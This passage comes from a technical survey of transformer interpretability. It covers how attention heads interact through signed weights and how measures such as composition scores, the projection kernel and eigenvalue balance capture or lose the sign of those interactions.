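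Normalisation complicates the sign further. In the main paper, Kerce and Fox normalise each channel before the value table reads it. Leaving aside the mean and the shift, the weight between the two heads for entry $d$ of the values becomes

$$\sum_k v^{(2)}_{gk}\, \frac{\gamma_{k,d}}{\sigma_k}\, o^{(1)}_{kh}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of channel $k$ at the given position, and $\gamma_{k,d}$ is a learned gain. The standard deviations are always positive, but they differ between channels and change from token to token. In the example above, with all gains equal to 1, the total is −0.5 if both standard deviations are 1. If the second channel's standard deviation is 2 instead, the total is 1 − 0.75, or +0.25. The sign of the link between the same two heads can therefore change from one position to the next.

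Separate normalisation makes the sign of a two-layer link depend on the text whenever the terms of the sum have different signs. Ordinary layer normalisation can't do this, because it divides the whole vector by one number.

Each channel has one gain per entry, 86 in the models with 516 dimensions, so the effective weight varies between entries. A gain can also be negative, which reverses its entry before any routing weight applies. Gains normally start at 1 and probably stay above zero in most cases, but Kerce and Fox do not report the trained values. The sign of a path weight is therefore enough to determine what happens to the normalised channel, but one also needs the gains to know what happens to the stream's own contents.

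With a frozen token stream, these value paths between layers do not exist. Path weights within a layer remain, and each describes how a block of the token's embedding reaches a channel of the context stream. If the value and output projections are identities, as in the frozen mode of the companion paper's appendix, each head has a single path weight of +1, from its own channel back to the same channel, so no path weight is negative. The published losses do not show which mode the tables come from, because *The Dual-Stream Transformer* labels the same four losses token-factored in the main text and frozen in the appendix.

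### Subtracting, cancelling and inverting

A negative path weight always adds a sign-reversed copy of the source to the target channel, but the effect depends on what the target already contains. Suppose each channel has two entries, the first of which represents some feature. If the source holds (2, 0), the path weight is −1, the head attends only to the current position, and normalisation has no effect, then the head adds (−2, 0) to the target.

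| Target before | Target after | Effect on the feature in the target |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (2, 3) | weaker |
| (2, 3) | (0, 3) | cancelled |
| (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | inverted |
| (0, 3) | (−2, 3) | newly present, with a negative sign |
| (−2, 3) | (−4, 3) | stronger |

A negative weight can cancel a feature only where the target already has it with the same sign as the source. If the write is larger than the value already there, it inverts the feature. In the last two rows, the "inhibitory" weight instead adds a feature that was absent or strengthens one that was already negative.

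The source channel still holds (2, 0) in every row of the table, and any other head can read it. The negative routing that Kerce and Fox describe as suppressing the source's content can do so only if the path leads back to the source channel. A head that attends to the current position and has a path weight $w$ back to the same channel multiplies the channel's contents by $1 + w$. A weight of −0.5 halves them, and a weight of 0.3 makes them 30% stronger. If the model normalises the channel before later heads read it, halving or strengthening the entire channel makes no difference to those heads' values, so a change matters only if it affects some of the channel's contents more than others.

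Most heads also attend to other positions, where the source and target belong to different tokens. In the first layer, each channel holds a block of the current token's embedding. If a head at the second occurrence of "box" attends to the first, with a path weight of −1 back to the same channel, it cancels that block because the two embeddings are identical. If a head at the word "it" attends to "key" in the same way, the channel then holds the difference between the two words' embeddings, which is new content rather than an empty block. Attention also scales the effect. Kerce and Fox note that their heads typically spread attention over two or three tokens, so a path weight of −1 may subtract only a third or a half of what each token holds.

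The example also assumes which sign stands for the feature in each channel, and this too is partly a convention. Reversing the sign of everything the embeddings and blocks write to channel 3, and of every weight that reads the channel, would leave the model's predictions unchanged if the channel's entries average zero. If they don't, the final normalisation would give a different result, because it subtracts the mean of the whole vector. In either case, every path weight between channel 3 and another channel would change sign. A path that begins and ends in the same channel would keep its sign, such as the path from channel 2 through head 1 and back, whose two negative cells multiply to +1.

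## Other designs that let heads mix

Kerce and Fox designed their routing tables for people to read. Most other designs that mix heads within a layer were meant to improve performance, and their inventors have published little about the signs of the weights. Some of these designs mix the heads' attention patterns and others mix their values, and a negative weight has a different effect in each case.

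### Patterns and values

In pattern mixing, a head keeps its own values but averages them with a combination of several heads' attention patterns. Let $A^j_{ik}$ be the attention that head $j$ pays from position $i$ to position $k$, $v^h_k$ the value of head $h$ at position $k$, and $c_{hj}$ a learned weight. The result of head $h$, before the output projection, is

$$r^h_i = \sum_k \Big(\sum_j c_{hj}\, A^j_{ik}\Big)\, v^h_k$$

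In content mixing, a head keeps its own attention pattern and averages a combination of several heads' values, with learned weights $m_{hj}$:

$$r^h_i = \sum_k A^h_{ik} \Big(\sum_j m_{hj}\, v^j_k\Big)$$

Suppose head 1 attends only to "key" and head 2 only to "box", and head 1 gives itself a weight of 1 and head 2 a weight of −1. Pattern mixing gives $v^1_{\text{key}} - v^1_{\text{box}}$, so head 1 subtracts its own value for "box", a word it does not attend to. Content mixing gives $v^1_{\text{key}} - v^2_{\text{key}}$, so head 1 still reads only "key" but subtracts head 2's value for that word.

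The two operations also differ in what they add to an ordinary layer. If one collects the terms that belong to a single attention pattern, pattern mixing multiplies $A^j$ by the first matrix below, and content mixing multiplies $A^h$ by the second:

$$\sum_h c_{hj}\, W_O^h W_V^h \qquad\qquad W_O^h \Big(\sum_j m_{hj}\, W_V^j\Big)$$

The bracket in the second expression has the same shape as an ordinary value matrix, so an ordinary head could have learned it directly. Its rank is at most the width of one head, which is 64 in GPT-2 small, whereas the sum in the first expression can reach rank 768 in a model of that size. In *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024) prove a matching theorem that mixing attention weights across $H$ heads through a fixed table is equivalent to making each head's value and output projections $H$ times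 as wide.

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim instead in *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* that the two operations are equally expressive, because the output projection can make up for the different order of the sums. The limit on rank makes this false in general. Kerce and Fox's value tables also mix content, but they replace the dense value matrices and so restrict the model.

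### Mixing attention patterns

Pattern mixing goes back to *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020), by Noam Shazeer and four colleagues, which has no connection with the similarly named paper by Merullo and colleagues. A talking-heads layer has two tables with one number for each ordered pair of heads. The first table combines the scores $s^j$ from the heads' queries and keys before the softmax, and the second combines the attention weights after it:

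$$A^h = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_j b_{hj}\, s^j\Big), \qquad \tilde{A}^h = \sum_j c_{hj}\, A^j$$

A negative $b_{hj}$ makes head $h$ attend less to positions where head $j$ has a high score, but the softmax keeps every weight at or above zero. A negative $c_{hj}$ acts after the softmax, so the combined weight can be negative, and the head then subtracts that position's value vector, scaled by the weight's size. The sign-flip symmetry limits what one can infer from either table, because flipping the signs of a row of the second table and of that head's value matrix leaves the model unchanged, as does flipping a column of the first table and that head's query matrix.

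Shazeer and colleagues found that talking heads improved masked language modelling, in which a model fills in hidden words, and later performance on language comprehension and question answering. They plot the learned tables with their signs but discuss only how far the tables are from diagonal, which measures how much the heads mix.

The Differential Transformer, a later design, groups heads in pairs and subtracts the second head's attention pattern, multiplied by a learned number $\lambda$, from the first's. This is meant to cancel noise that the two patterns share. Peng and colleagues show that, without the design's extra normalisation, the subtraction is pattern mixing after the softmax with weights of 1 and $-\lambda$.

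In all these designs the table stays fixed after training. Dynamically composable attention, the design that Xiao and colleagues propose, computes a new table for every pair of positions. If $a_{ik}$ is the row of $H$ numbers that the heads assign to positions $i$ and $k$, the layer replaces it with

$$\tilde{a}_{ik} = a_{ik}\left(I + U_i + D_i + U'_k + D'_k\right)$$

The network computes $U_i$ and $D_i$ from the position that is attending, and $U'_k$ and $D'_k$ from the position it may attend to. The $U$ tables mix numbers across heads, and have rank 2 to reduce computation. The $D$ tables are diagonal, so they only scale each head's own number. Their entries lie between −1 and 1, so together the two $D$ tables can multiply a head's own number by anything from −1 to 3. The layer applies the operation once before the softmax and once after it.

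Xiao and colleagues give the example of a head that can turn "apple" into "fruit" but has trouble finding the right word to convert. Mixing lets it use the attention pattern of another head that does find the word. They also describe mutual inhibition, where activity in one head reduces another's, but they illustrate it with idealised tables of mixing weights, not ones from a trained model. The main evidence is that their model with 6.9 billion parameters did better than an ordinary one with 12 billion, both in predicting text and on other tasks. The mixing weights change with every pair of positions, so no pair of heads has a single sign, and one could only count how often its weight is negative.

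### Mixing values, or sharing a matrix

Peng and colleagues propose a design that mixes keys and values through two separate tables, then normalises the heads' outputs. If the number of heads stays the same, one can multiply both tables into the key and value matrices, so the design can compute only what an ordinary transformer with the same normalisation can. Their results fit this. Without the normalisation, the design behaved almost exactly like an ordinary transformer. With it, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.39%, compared with 45.67% for normalisation alone and 45.88% for the ordinary model.

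The tables probably help by making training easier. Models with them stayed stable at a learning rate of 0.003, three times the highest stable rate of the other models. Peng and colleagues trained each model at its own highest stable rate. They report losses and benchmark scores but do not analyse the signs in the learned tables.

*Interleaved Head Attention* (Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues, February 2026) mixes more of the head at once. It gives each head several "pseudo-heads", usually as many as the layer has heads, and each pseudo-head's query, key and value is a learned combination of those of all the original heads. Each head can compare every pseudo-query with every pseudo-key, so in a layer of eight heads it can form up to 64 attention patterns instead of one. Duvvuri and colleagues present the design as a way to improve performance, not to study signs. They report, for example, a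 gain of 10–20% on a test of finding one item in a long text that also contains similar distractors.

Knocking-heads attention may look like content mixing, but no head receives another head's values. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knocking-Heads Attention*, multiply every head's values by the same learned matrix $T$:

$$\tilde{v}^h = T\, v^h \quad \text{for every head } h$$

Knocking-heads attention applies the same matrix $T$ within every head, so the matrix for all heads together is $I_H \otimes T$. Kronecker mixing instead uses $M \otimes I_{d_h}$, which combines heads with the same weights in every dimension. In knocking-heads attention, the heads influence one another only during training, when all of them contribute to the updates of $T$. After training, multiplying $T$ into each head's value matrix gives an ordinary transformer. Zhou and colleagues also tested a nonlinear version,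 a small network shared by all heads, which cannot be merged into the value matrices.

The shared matrices start out diagonal, so at first each head works almost as if the matrices were absent. When they started out random instead, the loss settled at a much higher level. Queries and keys can also have shared matrices, but the one for values helped most. In a model with 6.6 billion parameters, it lowered the loss by 0.017, compared with 0.007 for the query matrix and 0.008 for the key matrix.

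After training, the value matrices had also moved furthest from their diagonal start, with low diagonal entries in every layer. The query and key matrices kept high diagonal entries for some dimensions. Zhou and colleagues interpret the low diagonals as "aggressive head-sharing". The low diagonals show that training made heavy use of the shared matrix, but that matrix recombines the dimensions within each head. Only the product of $T$ and each head's value matrix affects the output, so the model could produce the same outputs with a very different diagonal.

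Another of their experiments suggests that much of the benefit does not come from sharing. They varied the number of value heads used by the model's 32 query heads. The nonlinear version lowered the loss by 0.024 with four value heads, and still lowered it by 0.017 with only one, where there was nothing to share. The published plots of the linear matrices don't show which entries are negative, because they cut off values below 0 and above 1, making a negative entry look like a zero.

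### Negative attention weights

Cog Attention allows negative attention weights, so the OV matrix is no longer the only part of a head that can invert a signal. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights*, apply the softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restore the signs:

$$A_{ik} = \mathrm{sign}(s_{ik})\, \frac{e^{|s_{ik}|}}{\sum_{l} e^{|s_{il}|}}$$

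In Cog Attention, a score of −3 gives a weight as large as a score of 3, but negative. An ordinary softmax would almost ignore that position. The absolute values of the weights add up to one. The signs apply to pairs of tokens within one head, so Cog Attention does not connect heads directly, but it lets a head copy one token and subtract another at the same time.

In a small study of the signs in trained models, Lv and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and a Cog model, each with 141 million parameters, and used path patching on 100 IOI sentences to find an influential head in each. Both heads work by eliminating the repeated name. The ordinary head attends strongly to that name, and its OV matrix suppresses whatever the head attends to, so any attention to the right name suppresses that name too. The Cog head gives the repeated name a negative attention weight and the right name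 hardly any weight.

The two heads' OV matrices differ accordingly. Lv and colleagues score them from −1, for a matrix that inverts what it reads, to 1, for one that copies it. The ordinary head scored −0.95 and the Cog head 0.78. Lv and colleagues argue that the Cog head's matrix is free for "refinement", which would give a score near 0. But 0.78 is much closer to the score for copying, and a head that copies with a negative attention weight subtracts what it reads.

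The Cog model kept an ordinary softmax in its first and last layers because training was slower otherwise. When Lv and colleagues used Cog Attention in the last layer, the weights there were almost always all positive or all negative. An ordinary head with the opposite OV matrix can do anything that a head with all negative weights can, so negative weights add little in that layer. Across seven benchmarks, the Cog model averaged 44.35% against 42.98% for the ordinary transformer, a lead of 1.4 percentage points. The lead was 1.9 points for models with 600 million parameters and 0.7 points for models with a billion.

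### Suppression by a router

Directional routing gives a model a separate mechanism for suppression. Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, equips each head with four learned directions $d_1, \dots, d_4$, all vectors of length one. In each layer a small network, the router, averages the residual stream over the whole text and computes a number $r_k$ between 0 and 1 for every direction. The layer then removes part of the head's output $o$ along each one:

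$$o' = o - \sum_{k=1}^{4} r_k\, (o \cdot d_k)\, d_k$$

If $r_k$ is 0, the layer does nothing along that direction, and if it is 1, the layer removes that direction from the output when acting on its own. Several overlapping directions together can also reverse part of the output. In Taylor's trained model, the directions within a head were on average 75.9° apart, so they overlapped slightly. If $r_k$ is 1 for two directions at that angle, the layer reverses the part of the output midway between them and shrinks it to about a quarter of its original size.

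To interpret the directions, Taylor listed the ten tokens that each one raises most in the output. One direction gave conjunctions and punctuation, and another gave ends of sentences. These lists label what the model can suppress, but they don't measure signed influence between heads. The labels also depend on an arbitrary choice of sign, because replacing $d_k$ with $-d_k$ leaves the formula unchanged but produces a different list of tokens.

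The most striking result comes from a model with 433 million parameters, 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. Taylor tested induction, the ability to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text:

| Condition | Induction accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 93.4% |
| All routing switched off | 0.0% |
| Three induction heads removed | 92.5% |
| Control heads removed | 86.6% |

In a test of factual recall, removing the head that contributed most to the answer "Paris" slightly raised that answer's probability. Taylor concludes that the model needs the routing but that individual heads are interchangeable.

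The collapse is weak evidence about ordinary models. Training adjusted all the other weights while the router was running, and the average routing weight was above 0.5 in every layer. Switching off the router therefore sends later layers head outputs unlike those they received in training. Removing layer normalisation would probably ruin an ordinary transformer in the same way, but that would not show that normalisation performs induction. The comparison is also uneven, because switching off the router changes all 144 heads at once. The three induction heads may not have been the most important, since removing the control heads did more damage.

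Taylor anticipates part of this objection and replies that training could have made the routing weights small if the model had not needed them. However, a router of this kind normally starts with weights around 0.5, so the rest of the network would have adapted to suppression from the beginning. Taylor trained only one model of each type and leaves open whether ordinary transformers coordinate their heads in a comparable way.

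The router's formula has another problem, which Taylor does not discuss. A language model has to predict each token from the ones before it, but the router's average over the whole text includes later tokens. If the code follows the published formula, the model receives some information at every position about the tokens it is supposed to predict. This could explain part of the 31–56% reduction in perplexity that Taylor reports relative to a model without routing. The advantage was largest in the first ten positions, which have the most text ahead of them. Taylor also attributes this pattern to the averaging, but argues that it arises because averaging loses information about position.

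## Measuring coupling between heads from the weights

In Kerce and Fox's model, a table shows how strongly one channel feeds another. In an ordinary transformer, the link between two heads is a matrix. To compare thousands of pairs, researchers reduce each matrix to a single number. The commonly used measures give the size of the link but not its sign.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score in 2021. Let $W$ be the OV matrix of the earlier head, and let $R$ be the matrix with which the later head reads the stream: $W_{QK}$ for K-composition, its transpose for Q-composition and $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. The score is

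$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes. It reaches 1 only if each head uses a single direction and the two directions coincide.

A singular value decomposition helps to explain what raises the score. It splits a matrix into components, each of which reads one direction, multiplies what is there by a positive number (the singular value) and writes the result along one direction. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use it to rewrite the score, and Wang derives an equivalent formula:

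$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the $k$th direction that the later head reads and the $\ell$th direction that the earlier head writes. The weight $p_k$ is the $k$th reading direction's share of the sum of the later head's squared singular values, and $q_\ell$ is the $\ell$th writing direction's share of the same sum for the earlier head. The squared score is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines, in which directions with larger singular values count more.

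Suppose the stream has only three directions. The earlier head writes to directions 1 and 2, the later head reads directions 2 and 3, and both matrices are diagonal, so the heads share only direction 2.

| Earlier head, diagonal of $W$ | Later head, diagonal of $R$ | $C$ | $C^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 1) | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| (3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 3) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

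In the second row, the only nonzero entry of $RW$ is 3 × 3 = 9, and each head's norm is $\sqrt{10}$, so the score is 9/10. The heads share the same direction in every row, but the score ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 because it depends on how strongly they use that direction relative to their other directions.

This weighting makes sense if strong writes matter most, but it can hide a weak channel that the model relies on. Yamagiwa and colleagues also object to how the score responds to scaling. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but stretching single directions changes it. In the first row, tripling the later head's weight for direction 2 and dividing the earlier head's weight for it by three leaves the product $RW$ unchanged but lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3. In a model without layer normalisation, one could rescale every component in this way without changing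 any output, so the score would depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

Layer normalisation removes most of that freedom, but researchers must choose whether to include its learned scale in the weights. Wang multiplies the scale of each normalisation step into the matrices that read the stream before computing any score. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the original weights for their main comparison and report that this kind of preprocessing changes composition scores substantially. Two studies can therefore give different scores for the same pair of heads in GPT-2 small.

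The Frobenius norm also weights all input directions equally, but the vectors in a transformer's residual stream point in some directions more often than others. A high score may therefore come from directions that rarely occur in practice.

### Channels inside a head

Merullo and colleagues first computed the score for whole heads in GPT-2 small and found it too noisy to use, because pairs that earlier experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split each OV matrix into its 64 components and scored each one separately. They number the components from zero, largest first, so 8.6.2 is the third largest component of head 8.6.

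Scoring the components separately gave much clearer results. Component 8.6.2's score with the queries of name mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components, and the other inhibition heads had similar outliers. In V-composition, two components of duplicate token head 3.0 had similarly high scores with inhibition head 7.9. Merullo and colleagues found no such outlier for K-composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, so some heads may not communicate through narrow channels.

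To test whether the model uses these channels, they set one singular value of an inhibition head to zero, rebuilt the head's value and output matrices, and ran the model on IOI sentences. They then subtracted head 9.9's attention to the first mention of the repeated name from its attention to the correct name. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, but removing head 7.3's component had little effect.

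In another test, they kept one component in each inhibition head and removed the other 63. When they kept the component with the highest composition score, the average difference in attention fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept the largest component instead, it fell to 0.04. The largest component of an inhibition head thus contributes almost nothing to inhibition. This helps explain why scores for whole heads, which give the largest components the most weight, are noisy.

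The sign along a channel turned out to indicate a position rather than the amount of inhibition. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of the one vector that component 8.10.1 writes. The sign of the multiple determined whether the name mover avoided the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of which name was right. Which position counts as positive is arbitrary, because reversing both the reading and the writing direction of a component leaves the matrix unchanged.

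They also swapped the contents of the inhibition channels between pairs of nearly identical sentences. On average, the correct name lost 97.5% of its lead, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

In a different task, the model reads a list of objects, then the same list with one object missing, and must name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set three inhibition components to values that depended on the missing object's position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unedited model's accuracy with four. They needed the right answer to choose the values, so the gain measures how much information the channel can carry rather than how well the model can use it unaided.

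A high score does not guarantee that a task uses the link. Component 8.3.0 scores very high with the queries of head 9.9, a name mover, but removing the component lowered the difference in attention on IOI sentences by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues suggest that head 8.3 directs the name mover's attention to words that fit the context, though their attempts to steer it gave inconsistent results.

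### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues deal with dominant directions by ignoring singular values. They compare only the subspace the earlier head can write to with the subspace the later head can read from. In GPT-2 small, each subspace has 64 dimensions.

They measure the overlap through principal angles. To find the first angle, one chooses a vector in each subspace so that the angle between the two vectors is as small as possible. For the next angle, one does the same again, but with vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on until there are 64 angles. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90° means that the two vectors have nothing in common. The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines:

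$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

In each row of the example above, the principal angles are 0° and 90°, so the kernel is 1. For random subspaces with GPT-2 small's dimensions, the kernel averages 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 by Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula. A single fully shared direction would therefore be noticeable above chance, even if the heads used it only weakly.

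Because the projection kernel ignores strength, it also counts directions that have no effect. For K-composition, it uses only the later head's key matrix. If the head's queries never match a certain key direction, that direction doesn't affect attention, but the kernel still counts it in full, while the composition score gives it no weight.

Across all pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations of 0.89 for queries, 0.84 for keys and 0.87 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% on at least one measure, the correlations drop to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Part of the drop comes from how Yamagiwa and colleagues selected the pairs. A pair that misses the top 3% on one measure must be in the top 3% on the other, which lowers the correlation even if the measures agree fairly well. But the two rankings still have substantially different pairs at the top, where researchers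 usually look for circuits.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the rankings by how early each one listed the 36 heads that they had assigned to the known classes of the IOI task. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads belong to these classes.

| Link | Projection kernel | Composition score |
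|---|---|---|
| Output to queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Output to keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Output to values | 0.289 | 0.215 |

The kernel is clearly better for queries and keys. For values it does little better than chance, and two general-purpose similarity measures reached 0.409 and 0.428. The kernel is therefore weakest on V-composition, which matters most for signed interactions because signs multiply along it. The test also counts only heads from the IOI task as correct, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may pick up relationships that this task does not involve.

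### How far head pairs are from chance

Interpreting a composition score requires knowing what unrelated heads would score. Wang derives this baseline and applies it to seven models. He proves that randomly rotating one head's subspace while keeping its singular values gives an average squared score of exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this is 1/768, or about 0.0013.

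The spread around that average does depend on the singular values. With $G = R^\top R$ and $H = WW^\top$, and with $\mathrm{tr}$ for the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)} \left(\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,G^2}{(\mathrm{tr}\,G)^2} - \frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,H^2}{(\mathrm{tr}\,H)^2} - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

A pair's z-score is $C^2$ minus $1/d$, measured in standard deviations. In the example with three directions, where chance is 1/3, the three rows have z-scores of −1.1, 2.2 and −1.5. Wang calls a pair "super-coupled" if its z-score is 2 or more and "avoidant" if it is −2 or less, so only the second row counts as super-coupled.

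With this baseline, the score measures how selectively two heads are coupled, not how much passes between them. If both matrices were the identity, the later head would receive everything the earlier one wrote, but the squared score would be exactly $1/d$. Wang intends this, because such a pair favours no direction over any other.

He rearranges the calculation so that each pair needs only matrices as wide as a single head. The full map of GPT-2 small, which also includes the feed-forward neurons, then takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. The table gives the shares of super-coupled and avoidant head pairs for each kind of composition.

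| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

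Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70–89% of each model's pairs are at least two standard deviations from chance. In K- and Q-composition most of these pairs are super-coupled, but in V-composition avoidant pairs outnumber super-coupled ones in all seven models.

The Pythia figures for keys and queries need some caution because these models encode position by rotating queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between two tokens. Merullo and colleagues note that the score does not apply cleanly to such models, and Wang's formula leaves the rotation out. V-composition does not involve queries or keys, so its figures are unaffected.

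### What "avoidant" means

An avoidant pair merely has less overlap than chance. Wang describes the V-composition result as "active suppression", but a head has to read a signal to subtract it, and reading requires overlap.

Many avoidant heads also seem to share a good deal of the residual stream. For one pair Wang gives in GPT-2 small, from head 4.7 to head 8.10, a z-score of −36 would mean no overlap. A z-score of −2 for that pair corresponds to a squared score only about 6% below chance. At −10, the median for avoidant pairs in the model's V-composition, the squared score would be about 28% below chance. Other pairs have different spreads, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

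Random rotation is a weak baseline for trained heads, because they all work in a residual stream where some directions matter more than others. Wang therefore selects individual links with a stricter test, comparing each pair of heads with other pairs that have the same type of composition and the same distance in layers. By this test, 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links in GPT-2 small are exceptionally strong. Only 28 are exceptionally weak, almost all of them in V-composition.

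Wang leaves open why V-composition has so many avoidant pairs. One possible reason is that the residual stream already carries each head's output forward to the last layer, so a later head that copied the same content at the same position would often add nothing new.

### When coupling and avoidance appear

Wang followed two Pythia models through their public checkpoints. Before training, only 2–3% of pairs are more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many are more than two below. The table again gives the shares of super-coupled and avoidant pairs.

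| Training step | Pythia-160m, K | Pythia-160m, V | Pythia-2.8B, K | Pythia-2.8B, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 15% / 7% | 79% / 0% | 56% / 0% |
| 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 22% / 45% | 80% / 2% | 46% / 9% |
| 143,000 (final) | 50% / 27% | 21% / 63% | 55% / 14% | 27% / 50% |

Strong coupling appears first, within 1,000 steps. Wang concludes that avoidance appears only between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Most of the table fits this conclusion, but 7% of V-composition pairs in the smaller model are already avoidant at step 1,000.

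In the larger model, at least 6% of V-composition pairs went from super-coupled to avoidant. At step 1,000, 56% of the pairs were super-coupled and 44% were near chance, but by the end of training 50% were avoidant. Heads in this model apparently began by reading much the same directions that other heads wrote to, and this overlap later decreased.

The timing of these changes does not show when heads start to work together. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. Its previous-token heads formed one stage before the induction heads that use their output. Wang's count covers all pairs of heads at once, so it cannot distinguish heads starting to use each other's output from general changes in where heads read and write.

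### Why these scores have no sign

The composition score, the projection kernel and the z-score all depend on squares. Suppose the stream has two directions and the earlier head's OV matrix is the identity. If the later head's OV matrix is also the identity, it copies both directions. If it is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

it copies the first direction and inverts the second. The product $RW$ has entries of the same size in both cases, so its norm is $\sqrt{2}$ and the composition score is $\sqrt{2}/2$, or about 0.71. A later head that inverts both directions gets the same score.

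Wang proves more generally that multiplying $R$ from the left by any rotation or reflection doesn't change the score. In V-composition, the score therefore depends on which directions the later head reads and how strongly, but not on what it does with them. In K- and Q-composition, reversing the sign of $W_{QK}$ turns higher attention into lower attention but doesn't change the score.

The product of two OV matrices contains the sign of the interaction between the heads, because it does not have the sign ambiguity of a single routing weight. Taking the norm of the product discards that sign.

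### Eigenvalues and the trace

An obvious signed alternative uses eigenvalues. If a matrix maps a direction to a multiple of itself, the multiple is an eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue preserves the direction, a negative one inverts it, and a pair of complex eigenvalues rotates vectors within a plane. The balance of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

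It is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. The sum in the numerator is the trace.

This works fairly well for single heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that, in small attention-only models, the balance of a head's OV matrix correlates well with how much the head copies. Such tests often place the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ around the OV matrix to see whether attending to a token raises that token's score. *ReDeEP* (2024) treats the eigenvalues of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ as too computationally demanding to calculate and estimates the share of positive ones from the trace, with a correction. The trace alone can mislead, because eigenvalues of 5, −1, −1 and −1 have a positive sum although three of the four are negative. The eigenvalues can also be calculated with less computation, because the nonzero ones are the same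 as those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only as wide as one head.

For a pair of heads, one can apply the same formula to the combined product $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. The result describes the whole path, from what the earlier head reads to what the later head writes. But one may instead want to know whether the later head works against the earlier one, which requires comparing their two writes. If the later head attends only to its own position, and inputs point equally often in all directions, the average agreement between the writes is

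$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\left(W_{OV}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} (W_{OV}^{h_1})^\top\right)}{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

This is a cosine, so it lies between −1 and 1. The two signed measures can have opposite signs for the same pair of heads, as simple cases with two directions show.

| Earlier head | Later head | Composition score | Balance of the product | Agreement of the writes |
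|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Copies | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies | Inverts | 0.71 | −1 | −1 |
| Inverts | Inverts | 0.71 | 1 | −1 |
| Copies | Copies one direction, inverts the other | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies | Rotates by 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

When both heads invert, the path as a whole copies its input, but the later head cancels what the earlier one wrote. A result of 0 is also ambiguous, because a pair of heads that copies one direction and inverts the other gives the same result as a pair that rotates every vector by 90 degrees.

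One of the two heads in Adhikari's small IOI model has this mixture. Half the eigenvalues of its OV matrix are real and positive, and the rest are complex with negative real parts, so in any single sum for the head, copying in some directions would offset partial inversion in others. The other head's OV matrix copies what it reads without rotation or inversion.

Eigenvalues also fail to measure coupling when a head moves information from one part of the residual stream to another. A matrix that reads direction 1 and writes only to direction 2 has no nonzero eigenvalues, however strong the connection is.

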